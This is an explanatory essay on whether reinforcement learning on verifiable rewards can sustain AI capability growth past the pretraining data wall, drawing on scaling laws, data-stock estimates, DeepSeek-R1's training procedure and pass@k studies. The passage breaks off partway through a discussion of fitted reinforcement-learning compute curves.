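# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards get scaling past the pretraining data wall?

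## What is the data wall, and how is reinforcement learning supposed to get past it?

Large language models produce text one token at a time, with a token averaging about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of which people wrote and put on the web. For years the surest way to get a better model was to pretrain it with more computing power and more text. The data wall is the point at which pretraining datasets can no longer grow because developers have used up the usable human-written text. Since late 2024, a common reply to worries about the wall has been that models can keep improving through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that a computer can check and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The dispute is over how much models can improve this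 way.

### Why more compute calls for more text

Researchers score pretraining by log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would score about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Perfect prediction would score zero, which no model can reach on real text because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

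Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict this score from the size of the model and the amount of text. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models to find it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out its parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

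Here L is the log-perplexity, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text. Training compute, counted in single arithmetic operations or FLOP, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can increase either N or D. But if the developer increases only N, the third term stays the same, and the error approaches E + B/D^β as the model grows.

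The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best use of a growing budget is to increase N and D together, each with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which other researchers have since reproduced, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann's team tested the rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as an older model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

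### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares this rising demand with the supply. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They first predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but they revised the forecast heavily that year, and the revised figures supersede the originals.

The estimate of the text supply starts with Google's search index, which has an estimated 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these central estimates give around 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each input gives a median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

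Much of this is spam, boilerplate or near-duplicate text. From experiments in which other researchers filtered web text and then trained models on what was left, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web data without much loss of performance. An allowance for repetition pulls the other way. A model can go through the same text several times, though each pass adds less than the one before. Earlier work had found that repetition could make a dataset count for at most 3 to 15 times its size, and the authors cut the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes. The two adjustments nearly cancel. Keep a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, count it four times over, and about 400 trillion remain, which is where the supply and demand curves cross. (Epoch's summary gives the effective stock as about 300 trillion, with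 a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.)

Newer measurements support the forecast's allowance for repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text and compared them with models trained on fresh text. A token's second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all the repeats fell to one half after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At that average, five passes make a dataset count three times over and ten make it count five and a half times, so the forecast's range of 3 to 5 looks about right if results from such small models hold for large ones. The data wall also appears in the curves fitted to these results. For a fixed pool of text, performance stops improving near those numbers of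 passes, and beyond them more compute makes the model worse, whether it goes to more parameters or more passes.

The largest datasets in 2024 typically held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a second projection, which applies the 20-to-1 rule to the expected growth in compute, and got a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal model trained on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers often "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than the rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 moves the projected date up to 2027, and a factor of 100 moves it to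 2025.

Published dataset sizes have since grown more slowly than that. The trend would put the largest at nearly 60 trillion tokens by mid-2026, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. This is weak evidence about the date, because developers of the largest models often don't publish their dataset sizes, and slower growth could itself be a sign that good text is getting scarce.

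Even with a fixed dataset, developers can keep improving models by making them larger. Epoch calculates that this could provide the equivalent of up to another hundredfold of ordinary scaling before the gains level off.

The forecast also counts tokens, which differ in value. When small models were trained on every pairing of a public model recipe and a public text corpus from 2019 to 2025, the newest data gave 12.0 times more compute efficiency than the oldest at the largest budget, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7 times more. That budget was only 10¹⁹ FLOP, five billion times less than the run that would use up the stock, and the benchmarks were fairly easy. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so large ones may well gain less from careful selection. Most of the gain came from choosing better parts of the same web, which makes better use of the finite stock but doesn't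 add to it.

Text that models write themselves could add to the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues call such synthetic data one of the most promising ways out, and they expected developers to overcome the shortage by some such means. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so the main difficulty is quality rather than quantity. A model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer parts of human writing and drift towards uniform, unrealistic text, though mixing in human text helps. Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence for synthetic data mixed overall but much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can verify the output. They left open whether the benefit would extend to ordinary language. Synthetic data already makes up about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the pretraining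 corpus behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models.

### Learning from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results are easy to check. The model attempts the tasks, a program called the verifier checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The verifier can be an answer checker, a set of software tests, or a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. Developers had already been using reinforcement learning to make chatbots agreeable, but they scored the responses with a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a simple verification function.

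*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in unusual detail. Each training step for its experimental model R1-Zero began with 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning at length before giving a final result in a set format. The verifier compared that result with the known answer or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. It gave one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the format. Each answer then received a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all keep to the format, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in positively weighted answers more probable and those in negatively weighted answers less probable,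 with two limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or more than five million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions. The company had to supply the questions and a way to check the answers, but the model generated all the worked solutions. This appeals to anyone worried about the data wall because a developer with more compute can generate more solutions.

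Such a loop had already produced very strong play in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started from random play, with the rules but no human games to copy. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. The rules determined whether each game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, and training adjusted the network to predict that result better and to suggest the moves that the search had preferred. The improved network then played the next games. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the fully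 trained version lost none of its 100 games against it.

Language models got their version of this in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model (a model trained, mainly by RLVR, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

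OpenAI did not publish its method, so DeepSeek's R1-Zero became the clearer demonstration. DeepSeek took a base model (a model after pretraining and before any later stage) and applied RLVR directly, without first showing it human examples of good reasoning. Its score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of several answers counted as its response. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and some other accounts give 71.0% for the final score, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1, the finished model that followed, cost only about $1 million. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, with more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. R1-Zero was less impressive outside its training tasks. It mixed English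 and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was weak at writing and open-domain questions. To get a usable product, DeepSeek added training on human-style examples and training with learned models of human preference.

### What the reply has to assume

From results like these it is a short step to the claim that the data wall no longer matters much. That step relies on three premises:

1. Compute for RLVR can keep growing by large factors, and the growth keeps paying off in more capable models.
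2. The training signal does not run out: there will always be further tasks that a verifier can check and from which the model can still learn.
3. The gains carry over to other work, including work that no program can check.

All three are necessary. If the first fails, RLVR gives a large improvement once and then stalls because of cost or diminishing returns. If the second fails, a shortage of useful tasks replaces the shortage of text. The third is easy to overlook because the question didn't come up with pretraining, where a model that gets better at predicting all kinds of text tends to improve at all kinds of things. A substitute for pretraining would have to match that breadth.

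In chess the premises are easy to satisfy. The rules generate an endless supply of new positions, and the opponent in self-play is always exactly as strong as the learner, so the games never become too easy or hopelessly hard. Scoring a finished game takes almost no computation and is never wrong. AlphaZero's skill also didn't need to carry over to other tasks, because it only had to win at the game it had practised. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so skill at one game didn't transfer to another.

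Language has no set of rules that generates tasks, so someone has to write the problems or find a way for models to write them (as in attempts at self-play with language models). Each problem also needs a check that a wrong answer cannot pass. RLVR needs a better starting point than AlphaZero, which could begin with random moves because even random games end in a result. Random strings of tokens would almost never form a correct proof, so the base model must already succeed some of the time, as DeepSeek's did on 15.6% of the AIME problems. What RLVR can achieve therefore still depends on pretraining and the human text behind it.

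An essay published by Epoch AI in 2025 was optimistic about RLVR but described much the same limits. It expected RLVR to work best where the pretraining data already contains much of the relevant knowledge and solutions are easy to check, so it predicted very strong results in mathematics. It contrasted this with video editing. Instructions for the software are widely available online, but very little is written about how to judge whether a cut looks right, and a person has to spend time evaluating each edit. The essay guessed that most economically valuable tasks have the same two problems.

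## How far can the compute for reinforcement learning grow, and what has it bought?

OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI asked, in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, how long developers could keep making jumps of that size. The answer depended on how much smaller the reinforcement learning runs still were than the largest training runs overall, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

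OpenAI had not published absolute figures for either model, so Josh You looked at models from more open developers. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pretraining its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of its pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01%. The Nvidia and Microsoft figures are poor guides to how much compute it takes to advance the frontier, because both companies had first trained their models on chains of thought from stronger reasoning models. This step, called distillation, gives a model much of the skill before reinforcement learning starts.

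### When the cheap growth ends

Suppose that RLVR starts at R1's level and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest total training budget starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year. After t months the two are equal when

6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

which gives a t of about 11. With a tenfold increase every three months the answer is 8 months, and with one every five months it is 15. Josh You's own estimate was "perhaps within a year". The starting point may well be too low: if o1 used as much compute as R1, then o3 was already at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gap closes in six months.

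From then on, compute for RLVR can grow only as fast as training compute in general. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. Accuracy in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further tenfold increase yields about the same improvement. Unless better methods compensate, progress from scaling RLVR should slow about fivefold.

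Growth could also stop before the crossover. Developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to find out which problems and rewards work, and the compute for the final run doesn't include those experiments. Josh You warned that reasoning models might not scale as far as expected if this research overhead stays high, and also raised a possible shortage of suitable problems and doubts about fuzzier kinds of work. But better data and algorithms may have driven much of the progress so far. If so, progress could continue after compute growth slows.

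Leading developers don't publish how they divide their training compute, and there seems to be no public figure for RLVR's share in 2026. Outside observers thought that xAI's Grok 4 had almost reached parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining in 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. It isn't quite clear whether that total includes reinforcement learning. If it does, RLVR for those models used at most 170 times as much compute as R1's. That maximum amounts to a little over two tenfold increases in nearly two years, whereas the pace from o1 to o3 would have produced more than five.

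### Better models, or longer thinking?

Reasoning models cost more for each use because they produce long chains of thought. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from this longer thinking. His main evidence was a pair of charts OpenAI released with o1, one plotting the model's accuracy against training compute and the other against the compute it used to answer. By Ord's reading, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold improved results about as much as increasing answering compute threefold, and a 10,000-fold increase in the first was worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in the second.

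Ord agreed that training also makes longer thinking productive. In his example, training let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and this extra length improved results much more than training did at a fixed length. By his figures, a developer dividing its spending efficiently would increase the amount of thinking 10,000-fold for every hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. About 20% of the gain would then come from better answers at the same length and 80% from longer thinking.

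A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning tokens on every query. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than a dollar a day, but if the next big improvement needed a thousand times as many reasoning tokens at the same price per token, the subscription would have to cost hundreds of dollars a day. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could not turn a single large expense into a model that was better at every use, the way pretraining had. He estimated that AI companies would need 100,000 times their current total training compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining in the early years.

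Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that reinforcement learning makes models much better even at the same token budget. Josh You had argued that the jump in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling the training. Ord thought the charts were clear evidence against both claims. The charts are weaker evidence than that, since they cover one early reasoning model on one kind of test. It is also hard to separate the gains due to training from those due to larger token budgets, because the two effects depend on each other. A base model given a hundred times more tokens to think with would probably not match its trained successor, because it has not learned to use them.

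Training's inefficient use of compute may also be partly avoidable. As R1-Zero trained, its answers grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. When the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. This alone would halve the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute. Ord accepted this arithmetic, which explains some but not all of the gap he had measured between reinforcement learning and pretraining. Developers could narrow that gap by limiting answer length during training.

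### What improved while pretraining stood still

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using it as a basis for shared safety limits. Log-perplexity isolates pretraining well because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and a chain of thought does not lower it.

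GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%. After that, scores barely changed, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in its pretraining.

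Capability did not level off. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score per model. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI with Anthropic's log-perplexity figures and scores from Anthropic's in-house version of ECI. 机器之心 reproduces the scores for OpenAI's models from that reply, so they are Anthropic's measurements, not OpenAI's or Epoch's.

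| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Score on Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. o3 also beat GPT-4.5, which had the better base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is surely right, though it may not be the full explanation.

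The comparison between o1 and o3 is more useful for judging what further compute would add. Their base models were equally good, but o3 had ten times the reinforcement learning compute and scored 6.5 points higher. If compute grew fourfold a year and each tenfold increase kept adding 6.5 points, scores would rise by about four points a year, compared with 16.6 in Epoch's trend for the best models. One pair of models is weak evidence, and o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the early gain came from compute growing too fast to last.

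None of these comparisons isolates RLVR from other post-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a log-perplexity of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Only 3.7 offered extended reasoning, so some of the improvement had another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. But those models combined more reinforcement learning, more compute at use and longer chains of thought, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

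In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined a wider set of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well their base models predicted text written after all of them had finished training, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group improved, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

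The 6.9 points include every improvement over time that didn't show up in the base model's log-perplexity. Some of that came from more RLVR, and some from better fine-tuning data, longer thinking and distillation from stronger models. Distillation is a particular problem here because open developers can learn from the outputs of more advanced closed models, as Nvidia and Microsoft did from other companies' models, while the leading developers have no stronger models to learn from. For the contribution of RLVR's growth over those 18 months, 52% is therefore closer to a ceiling than an estimate. The calculation does leave out the initial jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, though, since all 19 models had already made it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models.

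### Pretraining picks up again

The flat stretch in OpenAI's curve ended in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

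The sevenfold figure has a fairly mundane possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that had piled up in the meantime, and then did a few larger training runs with compute it already had. The timing fits, and the account does not require AI systems to have sped up the research. It also suggests that the sevenfold figure will not last, because OpenAI can only apply those accumulated improvements once.

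Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI tested all 13 models on a small set of code from its own codebase, and newer models train on more code, so they could improve on this test without becoming much better at predicting text in general. A change of tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, may also have distorted the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose not to compare their own small models by log-perplexity on a fixed dataset because those models had also trained on different data.

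However, Ivanov measured log-perplexity separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measurements agreed closely across his open models, and his result hardly changed whichever he used. This makes the emphasis on code less worrying, though it doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's test set.

Anthropic's curve is the better check because it comes from another company with its own test data. It also steepens in 2026, but far less than OpenAI's. Log-perplexity fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Because the test data differ, the two companies' log-perplexities can't be compared directly, but their changes in pace can. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, so faster progress in pretraining looks real, but much of the sevenfold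 jump appears to be specific to OpenAI.

OpenAI's ECI scores did not rise faster when its base model improved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the scores in the table rose by about 17 points a year, close to Epoch's long-run trend, even though the base model improved a great deal. From GPT-4o to o3, they had risen by 22 points in less than a year without a better base model. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could hide the effect of better pretraining in benchmark scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. It is also possible that pretraining sped up just as the easy growth in RLVR ended, and that the two changes roughly cancelled out. Testing that would require compute figures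 that the companies have not released.

Pretraining seems not to have hit the data wall by the end of 2026. Raschka (2026) draws that conclusion from OpenAI's curve in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and compute figures from Anthropic support it. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than 5% of the 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues counted as usable. Even with ten times as many tokens per parameter, the run would need only 58 trillion. OpenAI's flat years probably resulted more from failed attempts at scaling than from a lack of text.

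That does not move the wall further away, because developers can lower log-perplexity without new human writing. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute instead of time. A plot against the number of distinct human-written tokens would be better evidence about the wall, but no leading developer has published one. The closest thing to a trial of RLVR without better pretraining is OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025, when the base models barely improved but capability rose quickly. In those same years, a developer could increase its reinforcement-learning compute tenfold with little effect on its total costs.

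## Is the training signal from checkable tasks unlimited?

More compute lets a model make more attempts at problems. How much the model learns from those attempts depends on how often it succeeds, and this limits how much training on any fixed set of problems can improve it.

### What one problem can teach

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which weights each answer relative to the others for the same problem. When two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its weight rises to +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. But the weights are all zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, so the model learns from a problem only while it solves it sometimes but not always.

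If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no correct one. At 0.1%, the chance is 98%. Problems that the model nearly always solves are just as wasteful, so training uses up useful problems as the model improves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that once a problem becomes too easy for a model, it usually stays that way. They got better final results by permanently dropping every problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

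Developers have some ways to make hard problems useful for training sooner. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to program in Q, a terse language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The model initially solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO taught it to write valid Q 89% of the time, but it still solved only 5.0% of the problems. The team trained another version by putting two worked examples in front of half the training problems and gradually phasing them out. That version solved 26.3% without any examples. Both versions also got partial credit for passing some of a problem's tests, which is probably why training could start from zero. The examples came from an existing dataset of Q programs, so this method needs some outside data in the areas where data is scarce.

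Even a useful attempt carries little information. A pass-or-fail verdict is worth at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The verdicts on R1-Zero's five million or so attempts therefore contained at most 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness. Late in training, each verdict covered an answer of about 9,000 tokens. In pretraining, by comparison, the model gets feedback on every token. At GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91, 9,000 tokens of text carry about 12,000 bits. That comparison flatters pretraining, because many of those bits are accidents of wording that are not worth learning, while the verdict concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. Still, it helps explain why reinforcement learning needs so much compute for each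 improvement.

The changes that RLVR makes to a model also seem to be small. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then distilled them into copies of the base model with only a few trainable parameters. The copies kept 84–97% of the trained models' accuracy, although their changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Some of that accuracy came from the base model, so the copies kept a smaller share of the improvement. A small change can also have large effects if the base model already has most of the necessary skills, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

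### New ability, or the old ability made reliable?

The usual test for this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99%. A high pass@k means the model can find a solution, even if it rarely succeeds on the first try.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions this way. The trained models were well ahead on a single try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. This happened with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Tests in programming and visual reasoning, which started from models with some later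 training, gave the same pattern. In one experiment the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
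| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. If training raises one rate to 80% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. Something similar happened on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The base model solved 23 of them at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

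Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since a wrong chain of thought sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and, excluding one unclear case, for five of six AIME problems. Guessing therefore explains little of the result, and it can't explain the similar pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

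Yue and colleagues think that RLVR depends on pretraining and is also limited by it. Attempts that differ greatly from what a model learned to produce in pretraining mostly fail, so training makes them even less likely. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they tested, because it introduces solutions from outside the model being trained.

In *ProRL*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies the base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, by Khatri and colleagues' count. But NVIDIA acknowledges in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that after thousands of steps progress stalled and the model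 sometimes got worse. Its remedy, BroRL, is to make many more attempts at each problem. This should help under GRPO, because with 500 attempts instead of 16, the model almost always produces a correct answer to learn from, even on a problem it solves 1% of the time. NVIDIA reported that the share of samples passing its filter during training rose from 41% to 62%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. The team trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 tries at each test problem. On most tests, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change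 in pass@1024 on a programming test.

A model can improve at 1,024 tries without learning anything new. If training raises the chance of success per try from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries rises from 10% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues proved that coverage can widen or narrow even when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 answers 72% of the time.

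*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found an even clearer case of ability that existed before training, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Within 64 tries, the base model could solve all 29 of the school-level problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Much of the early improvement came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

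So in small models and fairly short runs, RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. That is still valuable, because a correct answer somewhere among 1,024 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Reliability on short tasks also makes longer ones feasible. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about 0.1% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes them about 60% of the time. Problems that used to give no training signal then start to give one. Most of the experiments above used single questions with short answers, so they hardly test whether this happens. Yue and colleagues suggested continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit they found.

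### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tested each model on problems held out from the training set and fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, which is close to the fitted values for the paper's best method, a run reaches half the possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. More compute can then add at most the remaining 1%. On the logarithmic trend in OpenAI's charts, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding about the same amount.

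The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Developers can therefore use a shorter run to estimate where a method's performance will level off.

Several choices changed the ceiling. A larger model with 16 expert subnetworks outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup, and the formula for turning weights into parameter updates also affected it. Some of these effects depend on the rest of the method. When the team reversed one choice at a time from its full method, most versions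 ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it.

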